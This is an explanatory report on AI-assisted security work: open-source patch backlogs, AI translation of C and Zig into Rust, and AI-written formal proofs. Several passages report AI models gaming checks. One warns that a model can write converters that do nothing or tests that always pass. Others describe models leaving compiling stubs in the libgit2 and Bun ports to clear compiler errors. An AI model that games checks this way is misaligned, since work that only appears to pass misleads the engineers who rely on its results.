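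Firms that repair their own code move faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, the company's scanning tool. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to firms fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. OpenAI says that users of its scanner, Codex Security, marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed between March and June, while the tool automatically classified over 500,000 as fixed. The smaller figure is more reliable because a person marked each finding. Neither company says how serious these flaws were, so the totals can't be compared directly with the open-source ones.

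### When the reports got better, the work got harder

The data-transfer program curl has had trouble with both bad and good AI-written reports. In 2025, people hoping for a reward sent the project so many worthless ones that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the reward scheme on 1 February 2026. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that in a conference talk around the same time, he also acknowledged that AI tools can find flaws other tools have missed.

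Worthless reports stopped being a problem for curl in March, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but the number of reports rose to about double the 2025 rate. Some 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports on 1 July and planned to resume on 3 August, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026).

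A maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to study a detailed, plausible report. About five in six of curl's reports still did not lead to a confirmed vulnerability. Better AI models may therefore increase the burden on maintainers, because more reports deserve a careful answer.

### Patch the Planet sends people as well as reports

On 22 June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, announced Patch the Planet as part of Daybreak. A Trail of Bits engineer agrees with a project's maintainers on where help would be most useful, then spends a week on the project. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers reproduce each security finding, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and check it against the project's own documentation before a maintainer sees it. They also write patches and tests. The maintainers still decide which patches to accept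 and how to disclose the flaws.

In the first week the engineers opened 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and filed 51 public issues across 19 projects, including curl, Python and Go. By 22 June, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix, according to the list that Trail of Bits (2026) published. The list omits flaws that the team reported privately. It also includes useful changes that repaired no vulnerability, so the number of pull requests is not a count of repaired flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes new security checks for python.org, features for a cryptography library and a clearer confirmation message for Python's package index.

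Trail of Bits concluded that bugs had become easy to find, but that confirming them, rating their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept took much more work. Its engineers could remove duplicates fairly easily with simple AI tools that compare new reports with existing ones. False alarms and inflated severity ratings were harder to deal with, because models rated everything as critical unless told what the project considered a threat. Good security documentation at pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false alarms. Any project can write such a document once and use it to filter the results of every later search.

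Some maintainers can act quickly on good reports. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving the findings. That speed depends on having capable people available that day.

By early November, Trail of Bits listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had merged patches for 472 and had yet to decide on patches for another 207. The remaining 1,376, or 67%, had no patch. Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the existing patches, and most of the delay came before they had a patch to review.

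This is about seven merged patches per project, compared with slightly less than one in Anthropic's open-source work. The help with patches and the choice of projects probably both contribute to the difference. Maintainers apply to join Patch the Planet, so they are more likely to have time to respond, while many of the people who receive Anthropic's reports did not ask for them. The issue counts may also include ordinary bugs. The maintainers quoted on the programme's page praise its accuracy, and one says the supplied patches needed only "minor tweaks", but the organisers chose the quotations. Another maintainer quoted there expects to need a while to work through all the findings.

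### What OpenAI's Defense Factory adds

OpenAI also built a system, the Defense Factory, to find and fix flaws in its own services. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, it started as an urgent effort by more than 250 people. AI agents now repeatedly list the company's systems, search them for flaws, try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy, identify the team responsible and prepare a patch. People review important changes, and further checks test whether the deployed fix works.

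The agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% by running the software. After that test, the false-alarm rate was 0.81%. Open-source programmes could benefit most from copying the practice of reproducing a flaw before reporting it, though this misses some real flaws. OpenAI found that a test could fail because of a missing dependency or a different configuration, even when the flaw might be real.

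OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes but does not give the total. That rate is far below the share of wrong patches that experts found after DARPA's contest, but the two figures measure different things. Engineers roll back a patch when they notice it causing problems, while the experts also counted patches that left the flaw in place.

Much of the Defense Factory has no equivalent in open-source software. OpenAI told its staff that the sprint took precedence over everything except critical business operations, and its agents could assign a flaw to a team whose job was to fix it, but nobody can order volunteer maintainers to put such work first. Even OpenAI found a delay between merging fixes and running them on its machines, and that delay is usually much longer when the users are other organisations.

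### How long would the queue take to clear?

According to Anthropic's figures, the total of reported flaws rose by 3,491 between 22 May and 2 November, while the total of known patches rose by 532. That is about 149 new reports and 23 patches a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

If *a* new flaws arrive each week and maintainers repair *r*, a queue of *B* flaws clears in *B*/(*r* − *a*) weeks, provided that *r* is larger than *a*. At Anthropic's rates, the queue would never clear. Even if the company sent no more reports, clearing the existing queue would take nearly four years. To clear it within one year while reports kept arriving, maintainers would have to patch about 235 flaws a week, ten times as many as now. The situation is somewhat better than this, because maintainers may reject some reports and Anthropic misses some fixes. The patched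 share has also doubled since May, so the average may understate the current rate. But these corrections are too small to close a tenfold gap.

A hypothetical project with assumed hours shows more clearly what would help. Its maintainers have 20 hours a week for security and receive seven reports a week, about as many as curl does. One of the seven describes a real vulnerability. Judging a report takes two hours. Fixing a flaw takes eight, with six to write and test the patch and two to review and release it. The project starts with 30 confirmed flaws waiting to be fixed.

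Reading reports takes 14 of the 20 hours, which leaves time to repair three flaws every four weeks, but four new ones arrive in that time. The table shows the effect of different changes.

| Change | Hours left for repairs each week | Repairs per week | Weeks to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.75 | Never |
| Unreviewed patches for every flaw, 40% of them wrong | 6 | 1.15 | 195 |
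| Outsiders filter out the false reports | 18 | 2.25 | 24 |
| Outsiders supply a correct, reviewed patch for every flaw | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Maintainers' hours double | 26 | 3.25 | 13 |
| No new reports arrive | 20 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Outsiders filter reports and supply reviewed patches | 18 | 9 | 4 |

Stopping the reports is the fastest single change, but it helps only while the pause lasts, and attackers could still find the unreported flaws. Doubling the maintainers' hours works almost as well, if the project can find another person who knows the code. Filtering gives maintainers three times as many hours for repairs. Supplying reviewed patches helps more, because it cuts the time each repair takes to a quarter. Doing both is far better than either.

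Unreviewed patches help very little. The 40% in the table is close to the share of patches that experts rejected after DARPA's contest. The calculation assumes that maintainers spot each wrong patch after two hours and then spend eight hours on their own repair. If they miss one, the queue shrinks faster but the flaw may remain.

Reviewed patches therefore shift most of the work from maintainers to security engineers, who are also scarce. Trail of Bits committed its entire research staff to the first stage of Patch the Planet, and two-thirds of the issues still had no patch by November. Anthropic's outside firms also have a queue of confirmed flaws. Still, hiring more security engineers and moving them between projects is much easier than finding a new maintainer for each library. Each engineer would need time to learn a project's code, and maintainers would have to make the final decision.

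The companies' funding does not match this shortage well. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in AI credits but only $4 million in donations, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, again in credits, for patching open-source software and automating the work, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI's later $1 billion commitment, described in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, does include training and technical help along with subsidised AI. Credits can pay for reproducing flaws and drafting patches, but they do not pay a person to check the result. *Operation Patchlight* would give grants to non-profits whose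 staff do that checking, so it would address the problem that appeared in 2026 better than more free AI would.

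## How well can AI translate C into Rust?

Translating a library into Rust removes nearly all its memory-safety flaws without anyone finding them first, which would spare maintainers much of the queue that built up in 2026. AI models can now translate hundreds of thousands of lines of C into compiling Rust in days or weeks. The Rust version must also behave like the original, and confidence that it does depends mostly on the tests available for comparing the two.

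### What a C pointer leaves out

A function of a few lines is enough to show the difficulty. This one takes two pieces of text and returns the longer:

```c
char *longer(char *a, char *b) {
    if (strlen(a) >= strlen(b))
        return a;
    return b;
}
```

Text in C is a run of bytes that ends with a zero byte, and `char *` is the address of the first byte. `strlen` counts bytes until it reaches the zero. `longer` returns one of the two addresses its caller supplied, so the result is valid only as long as the original text is, and nobody should free it separately. But a function that returned a fresh copy of the longer text could begin with the same line, and its caller would have to free the copy. C programmers tell the two cases apart by reading the documentation, the function's body or other code that calls it.

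In Rust, borrowed text and an owned copy have different types, and the programmer has to choose between them in the function's first line. Rule-based translators such as c2rust avoid the choice. They convert each C construct by a fixed rule, so the output for this function looks roughly like this:

```rust
unsafe fn longer(a: *mut c_char, b: *mut c_char) -> *mut c_char {
    if strlen(a) >= strlen(b) { return a; }
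    return b;
}
```

The pointers are still bare addresses. If a caller passes text that lacks its final zero byte, `strlen` runs on into neighbouring memory just as it would in C. The translation behaves like the original and is hardly any safer. Galois, a US research company, describes c2rust's output in Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* as unsafe, verbose and unidiomatic, meaning that no Rust programmer would write it that way. The version that a Rust programmer would write is closer to this:

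```rust
fn longer<'t>(a: &'t [u8], b: &'t [u8]) -> &'t [u8] {
    if a.len() >= b.len() { a } else { b }
}
```

Here `&[u8]` is a borrowed run of bytes that carries its own length. The label `'t` ties the result to both inputs, so the compiler rejects code that uses the result after either text no longer exists. To write this line, a translator must know that no caller frees the result or changes the text through it, which depends on code that may be thousands of lines away. Language models are useful because they can often infer such facts from how other code uses a function, as a programmer would.

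### From C files to checked Rust

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) is one of the more detailed accounts of a modern translation pipeline. It describes IDEAS, a tool that two Intel researchers built for TRACTOR, DARPA's programme for translating C into safe Rust automatically. In IDEAS, ordinary software decides what to translate next and where the result goes, and the AI model only writes the Rust.

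The tool first splits the C code into functions, data structures and global variables, and sorts them so that each comes after whatever it depends on. It sends pieces with circular dependencies to the model together. Along with each piece, the model receives the Rust translations of the functions that piece calls directly, one-line signatures for its indirect dependencies, and examples of C code that uses it.

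Those examples matter most for pointers of type `void *`, which are addresses with no information about what is stored there. In one library, the header of an array holds such a pointer to a hash table, and the table's type can be determined only from a function elsewhere in the code. IDEAS ranks the C functions that use a piece of code by how many difficult constructs they contain and sends the model the highest-ranked. With that help, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified the correct type in all ten attempts.

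Data structures come early in the translation order, and a mistake in one can break every function that later uses it. IDEAS therefore has the model write code that converts each structure from C to Rust and back, along with tests to check that no data is lost. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model can defeat this check by writing converters that do nothing or tests that always pass.

The translated code then has to compile. IDEAS starts every Rust file with a line that makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks, and it asks the model again whenever the build fails. It then connects the new Rust function to the old C program through a small wrapper and runs the project's tests, if there are any, on the combined program. If the tests fail, it discards the Rust function and translates the original again.

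Testing the two versions against each other, called differential testing, catches mistakes that the compiler accepts. The safe Rust version of `longer` contains such a mistake. If a program stores "cat" in a 64-byte buffer and passes the whole buffer, the C function counts three bytes and the Rust function counts 64, so they may return different answers. Differential testing would expose this as soon as one input was a partly filled buffer. Finally, people review the code, often with help from another model whose only task is to look for mistakes.

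Other TRACTOR teams rely more on formal methods. Galois and its partners are building two tools, CRISP and CLEAR. CRISP rewrites C in small steps and uses program analysis to guide and check the AI models' proposals. CLEAR compares the C and Rust versions using a mathematical model of LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages can produce. It is meant for concurrent programs, which run several threads at once and can have timing errors that ordinary tests easily miss. ForCLift, a $5 million project led by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, aims to certify each translation with formal models of both languages. When it was announced in 2025, Alvin Cheung, one of its leaders, said that extending the method to C and Rust was still "a complex and unsolved problem". Neither team's description includes measurements, so the results that follow are Intel's.

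### What has TRACTOR measured?

TRACTOR's evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory assembled 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, each chosen to exercise a feature that makes memory safety difficult. Arvinte and Cornelius count a translation as successful only if it passes all of a project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 successfully translated 73 of the 80 without any test feedback, and 75 when IDEAS sent it the test failures. The same feedback raised GPT-5.4's count from 63 to 70.

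Claude's translations passed 99.4% of the individual tests and succeeded on 75 of the 80 projects (94%). The project figure matters more to anyone who has to install a finished library. Both figures may overstate the models' ability, because some projects have only one test and the tests cover only behaviour that the C standard defines. On the other hand, the models are not the newest, and these projects are difficult for their size.

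Intel researchers also translated a program closer in size to real software, the example command-line tool of libgit2, a C library for the version-control system Git. They turned about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of safe Rust with no unsafe blocks. They left out libgit2's own tests to find out how well a person could repair a translation that only the compiler had checked. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the code in about 4,600 pieces, at an average cost of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. No piece failed more than four times in a row before it compiled.

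The translation did not work. The help command ran, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. It crashed because the code checked whether two pointers held the same address instead of whether the values they pointed to were equal, so the result was always false. Some file-handling functions were also missing because the model had left stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do nothing.

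Repairing these faults took $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of a person's time, spread over four sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is little for so large a program. The program then completed libgit2's benchmark script without crashing, and its `git blame` output matched the original's bit for bit on Git's own repository. But one script and one command exercise only part of the program, and the full test suite might reveal many more faults.

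For neglected libraries, Intel's most useful result may be its test generator. C has no standard testing framework, so even old libraries' existing tests are hard to reuse. The researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 of the C libraries from the same set, with the goal of reaching every branch, meaning every outcome of every decision in the code. On average, the tests reached 88% of branches and cost $13.20 per library, with a median of $4.20. Translations guided by these tests were no worse than those guided by tests that experts had written.

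This partly answers the objection that the libraries most in need of rewriting are the hardest to check. But the largest of them had only 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius say that scaling to millions of lines would need careful design. Also, a test that reaches a branch once doesn't show how the branch behaves for every value.

### Google's replacement of giflib

giflib reads and writes GIF images and dates back to the days of MS-DOS. It is the kind of library that Bradley and Sastry have in mind, since it is old, widely used and reads files from strangers. In 2026 Google used AI to help rewrite it in Rust and so reduce the risk from memory flaws, as Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* explains.

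Google's security team used an automated migration process and differential fuzzing, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). For an image library, differential fuzzing means randomly altering GIF files, giving each one to both versions and comparing the decoded pictures and the errors. When the versions disagree, the translation may be wrong or the C code may have a bug that the Rust code does not share, and a person often has to decide which. The new library stayed compatible with the old one and ran about as fast. InfoQ reports that the project also showed that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

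Compatibility is unusually important for this library. On the project's page, GIFLIB's developers warn contributors not to redesign it because "applications beyond counting would break if you did". When they changed the interface slightly in version 5 to fix known problems, programs built for older versions could no longer use the new one as a shared library. On the same page, they ask for better regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

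Runtime Verification, a company that sells software verification, reported a similar experiment on a smaller scale. Its engineers rewrote a C parsing routine in safe Rust behind the same C interface and marked every place where the two differ on purpose. They used a fuzzer to compare the outputs of the two versions field by field. After they corrected one mismatch, the fuzzer found no others in 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the routine's edges (the possible steps from one block of code to the next). That is good coverage, but the test was short for a fuzzer, which often needs millions of attempts to reach unusual combinations of values.

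### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. He was tired of fixing use-after-free bugs and memory leaks one at a time. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and the result entered Bun's main codebase 11 days after the work began. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the method in detail. Sumner has a stake in the result, because Anthropic owns Bun and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

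Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each field of every data structure had to last, and recorded the answers in a table for the translating agents. After a trial on three files, he ran the process on all 1,448, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. For each piece, one instance wrote the translation, two others looked only for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.

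None of this code compiled at first. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and some stubbed out the functions that caused errors, as the model had in Intel's experiment. Sumner changed his instructions so that the reviewing agents rejected any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The agents then repaired failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux the suite made 1.39 million checks, and Sumner confirmed that no tests had been skipped or deleted.

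The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year of full-time work. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version and runs 2–5% faster in his benchmarks. He also lists 19 things that are known to have broken in the port, all since fixed. When he published these figures in July, the Rust version was still a preview for the general public, although Anthropic had been shipping it inside its Claude Code programming tool since 17 June.

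### Ladybird and GitHub took smaller steps

Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird web browser, ported part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in about two weeks. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) says he chose what to port and in what order, and steered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The port covers the stages that read JavaScript and turn it into bytecode, the compact instructions that the engine runs. It is about 25,000 lines of Rust, which he thinks would have taken him several months to write by hand.

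Kling required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. The new code passed 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own with no regressions. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script they ran. This is the strictest comparison among the large ports. It is possible because a compiler should always give the same output for the same input.

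GitHub's port was larger and slower. The company used Copilot to move its Copilot runtime, the program underneath its AI coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust. The port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The developers replaced the runtime piece by piece, connected old and new code through a standard interface, and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ reports that the port moved 800,000 lines of TypeScript, but *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) gives 800,000 as the number of lines of Rust produced.

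News headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). Toub's claim is a little more modest. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes him as writing that a single developer did most of the work in a few months, and that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

| Port | Original code | Rust produced | Time | AI cost | Checks and known defects |
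|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | About 780,000 lines | 11 days | About $165,000 | Full test suite passed; 19 regressions found and fixed |
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine (part) | C++ | About 25,000 lines | About two weeks | Not stated | Identical output; no regressions in 65,359 tests |
| GitHub Copilot runtime | TypeScript | More than 800,000 lines | About 14.5 weeks | $120,000, according to headlines | Automated tests and human review |
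| libgit2 command-line tool | About 112,000 lines of C | About 116,000 lines | Not stated | About $2,500 | Crashed until repaired; one script and one command checked |

Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of original code, and Intel's libgit2 translation cost about 2 cents. The models and their prices differ, but much of the gap probably comes from checking. Sumner paid for two reviewers on every line and for repairs until over a million checks passed, while Intel stopped when the code compiled.

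### How these ports differ from a neglected C library

None of the three large ports started from C. Zig is the closest, but Zig programmers usually pass an array together with its length, which C programmers pass separately or leave out. C++ programmers can use smart pointers, which record what owns a block of memory. TypeScript programs rely on a garbage collector and are already memory-safe, so GitHub's port is evidence that AI can move a large program between languages, but not that it can remove memory flaws.

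These projects also had far better tests than most small libraries do. Sumner's suite is written in TypeScript and runs Bun from outside, so it worked on the Rust version without changes. Tests for a C library are usually written in C and may call its internal functions, which no longer exist in the same form after translation. Kling could use a public suite that several browser makers share. Dnsmasq has no similar suite, and its maintainer asks volunteers to try new versions at home.

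The people in charge also knew their code thoroughly. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, and both he and Kling could recognise a wrong translation and decide which differences mattered. A new organisation would have to translate libraries its engineers had never worked on, perhaps without help from the one person who understands them. Bun and GitHub's runtime also belong to companies that could install the new version themselves, whereas a shared library has thousands of users who each decide whether to switch.

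Intel's results and Google's giflib translation are therefore better guides to the Great Refactor than the large ports, although the ports are better evidence of how much code a small team can translate quickly. Together, these projects suggest that current tools can translate a small library with a clear input and output, like giflib or xz. Nobody has yet shown the same for a neglected network program with few tests.

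### What can go wrong after the code compiles?

Most of Bun's 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list as part of an assertion, a check that programmers use to catch mistakes. Zig runs the code inside these checks in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent runs only in the version developers use for debugging, so a feature for web developers worked there but failed in the version users got, where the file was never added to the list.

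In another case, the Zig code ignored a stray byte at the end of some text, but the Rust function that replaced it halted the program. An attacker who could send such text to a server might have been able to crash it. The test suite, which makes more than a million checks, had passed before the merge, so it evidently missed these errors.

A faithful translation also carries over old mistakes. Bun's Zig code contained an off-by-one error (reading or writing one position too far) in a part of the program that real projects never reached. The agents copied the error and left in a temporary number that made the available space much smaller, so ordinary projects began to reach it. Rust's bounds check crashed the program before it wrote outside its memory, which is better than a possible vulnerability but still a failure for the user.

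Rust does not protect against logic flaws as it does against memory errors. Ubuntu's new Rust tools drew 44 security advisories, none of them about memory, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Models can copy logic flaws from the old code, and they can create new ones when they misunderstand what a check was for. A test catches a new flaw of this kind only if somebody thought to test the case that the check prevented.

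Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, made a related criticism of Bun's port. *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he asked why the tests had missed Bun's bugs in Zig if they were good enough to validate a million lines of Rust that no person had reviewed. Kelley had reasons to be annoyed, since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig, but his question is a good one. Part of the answer is that Sumner relies on the Rust compiler to rule out the old kinds of memory bug, so the tests only have to show that behaviour has stayed the same. Kelley is right that tests with gaps give weak assurance of that, as the 19 regressions show. Sumner did read much of the code himself, side by side with the Zig, but nobody could have read all of it in 11 days.

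Some unsafe code usually remains too. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are inside unsafe blocks, a share close to Android's. Most of those blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Bun also still includes large C and C++ components, such as Safari's JavaScript engine and the SQLite database. A memory flaw in any of them would be as dangerous as before.

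Errors also arise where Rust code calls C code. When Bun's agents ported code that closes a connection to another program, they passed the address of a block of memory to libuv, a C library that finishes closing the connection later. Rust automatically frees memory once the Rust code is done with it, so it freed the block a moment after the call, while libuv still had the address. The code compiled, but it would have caused a use-after-free and then freed the same memory twice. A reviewing agent caught the error before the merge.

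Every shared library that replaces C code has a boundary of this kind, because the programs that use it still expect the old C functions. A wrapper for `longer` would receive two bare addresses from a C program and have to rely on each one pointing to text that ends in a zero byte. If a C program calls `free` on memory that Rust allocated, the result is undefined behaviour, even when the code on both sides looks correct. Arvinte and Cornelius reject any wrapper whose signature differs from the original, but the code inside a matching wrapper still needs unsafe blocks. They consider such wrappers acceptable only until the rest of the program has moved to Rust. For a library as widely used as giflib, that could take decades.

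People must also be able to maintain the result. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou describes moving his company's Python command-line tool to Rust, one command at a time, with a model writing most of the code. He can roughly follow the code but could not have written it. He defends the approach by distinguishing a port, which keeps the old behaviour and tests, from a rewrite, which starts afresh and loses years of small fixes. That is a fair distinction, and he spent a month on reviews. But a developer who cannot write the language is poorly placed to judge a model's repair to a security flaw, and a C maintainer who inherits a Rust library would face the same problem.

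Sumner kept Bun's Rust close to the Zig partly for this reason, and anyone who understood the old code can follow the new. Kling stayed close to his original so that both versions would produce identical output, and he admits that his code reads very much like translated C++. Code translated this closely makes less use of Rust's protections, and Rust programmers find it awkward. Intel's tool produces safe Rust from the start, which gives stronger protection but moves further from the C that maintainers know. Sumner and Kling intend to tidy their code later, but each change could alter its behaviour again, so the comparison tests need to stay in use long after the translation is finished.

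## What would machine-written proofs add?

The tests that checked Bun's translation missed a bug that halted the program on a stray byte. A formal proof covers every input, so it can rule out such mistakes in both translated Rust and old C. Proofs used to take experts years, so they were limited to a few small programs. AI models have recently written proofs about real software in hours or weeks, but a person still has to state what the software should do and check that the statement is right.

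### A proof about a few lines of code

Heartbleed worked because OpenSSL trusted a message to state its own length. Suppose that the first two bytes of a message give the length of the data after them. This Rust function returns the data:

```rust
fn payload(msg: &[u8]) -> &[u8] {
    let n = 256 * (msg[0] as usize) + (msg[1] as usize);
    &msg[2..2 + n]
}
```

Rust's compiler accepts code that doesn't check the length a message claims to have. When a message claims more data than it holds, the program halts before reading neighbouring memory, so an attacker can't see that memory but may still knock the server offline. The compiler would also accept a version that read the two length bytes in the wrong order, because the result is still a valid number.

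To rule out both mistakes, a programmer has to write a specification. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, lets programmers put the specification next to the code. Here is a safer function, which only works out the length, in slightly simplified Verus notation:

```rust
spec fn stated(msg: Seq<u8>) -> int { 256 * msg[0] + msg[1] }

fn payload_len(msg: &[u8]) -> (r: Option<usize>)
    ensures match r {
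        Some(n) => msg.len() >= 2 && n == stated(msg) && 2 + n <= msg.len(),
        None    => msg.len() < 2 || 2 + stated(msg) > msg.len(),
    }
{
    if msg.len() < 2 { return None; }
    let n = 256 * (msg[0] as usize) + (msg[1] as usize);
    if n > msg.len() - 2 { return None; }
    Some(n)
}
```

`stated` defines the length in ordinary arithmetic, and the `ensures` clause specifies what must be true when the function returns. If the function returns a number, that number must be the stated length and the message must hold that much data. If it returns nothing, the message must have been too short. Only the lines in the last pair of braces run.

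The proof shows that the code meets its specification for every possible message. Verus turns the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver (*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, 2026). Z3 should need no hints for a function this short. Longer code needs hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The proof would fail if a programmer deleted either length check or swapped the two bytes.

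Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) are proof assistants, which build a complete proof and check every step of it with a small program called the kernel. Anyone can write the proof, including an unreliable AI model, because the kernel rejects wrong steps. But the kernel doesn't check whether the specification describes what the code should do. If a specification didn't say when a function may return `None` to reject a message, a function that rejected every message would pass.

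ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a larger example, a decompressor for the Zstandard format written in Lean. The program decodes each file using a table, and a fast decoder must be able to assume that every step leads to an entry that exists. The format's standard supplies three sample tables for testing, whereas a proof covers every table the program can build. Several AI models can now write that proof in about 20 minutes, though they had to change the table-building code to do it. The decompressor runs ten times slower than the usual one.

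### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The best-known proof about working software is for seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core) with about 8,700 lines of C. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts the effort at 22 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 for design, documentation, code and proof, including new tools and proof libraries. The group thinks it could repeat the work in under ten.

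In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), microkerneldude, one of seL4's developers, puts the cost of the verified kernel at less than $400 per line, excluding tools and libraries. A comparable unverified kernel cost a third to a half as much. The seL4 team wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C and spent 1.4 person-years per thousand lines of C. At that rate, the 100 million lines in the Great Refactor would take 140,000 person-years. That estimate is too low, because the effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size.

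The same developer's team later wrote a file system in Cogent, a memory-safe language, and the effort fell to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines. This supports Bradley and Sastry's view that Rust is a useful stage on the way to verification. But the Cogent figure comes from only two operations, totaling about 500 lines.

Because proofs are this expensive, engineers have mostly proved small components in which a mistake would also be expensive. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python use code from HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library. EverParse generates verified parsers from a description of a data format, and Microsoft uses it to check network packets in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. These parsers do the same job as `payload_len`, for formats with far more fields.

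Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, describes two more cases. Amazon's cloud service uses SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in statistics. SampCert's proof takes more than 12,000 lines, and its code runs more than twice as fast as a comparable unverified library at one task. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, after rewriting it in Rust. Its engineers write ordinary Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean, so they don't have to adapt their code to the proof.

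### Proofs that AI has written for real software

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result for a deployed library. Its system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent in a loop with Verus. The researchers tested it on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses. They supplied specifications for the library's public functions and a trusted set of mathematical facts, and Claude Fable 5 wrote all the specifications and proofs in between. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $467.

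The library's original verifiers reported that their work took three people five months. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because Sun and colleagues also chose the order of the work for the agent, and five months is calendar time. They picked this library partly because it already had a human proof to compare against.

They also tried chacha20, an encryption library that nobody had verified before. After people had written a formal version of the encryption standard, the agent produced the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, so computers that use a faster, processor-specific version run unproved code. Neither project changed any code that runs, so such proofs can provide assurance about software that people have already installed, which a rewrite cannot.

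In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved properties of xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days. Claude Code wrote about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 lines of proof for each line of code. The researchers' prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. They also planned the proof in detail and designed much of its intermediate layers, so the result shows what experts can do with AI but not whether a maintainer could do the same alone.

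The work on xv6 uncovered 11 bugs, some of which would have crashed the kernel. It also produced an unusually strong theorem, which concerns the compiled program itself and so holds even if the compiler made a mistake. The theorem covers every way that several processors can interleave their work, and power failures at any moment. It does not show that the system ever responds, or that one program cannot leak data to another.

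*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents writing new software along with its proofs. Philipp, who works for the German company secunet, had them produce cryptography, secure network connections and a messaging client in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. Three of the modules took 16 hours of his supervision and €150 of AI use. One of them took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks to do the same work. Philipp estimates a 20–40-fold saving but warns that this rests on a single comparison.

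| Work | Code | What the proof covers | Time and AI cost | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: curve25519-dalek | Deployed Rust library | Correct results for the public functions | 11.4 hours; $467 | Specifications, trusted facts and order of work |
| Sun and colleagues: chacha20 | Deployed Rust library, portable version | Agreement with the encryption standard | 15 minutes; $4 | Formal version of the standard |
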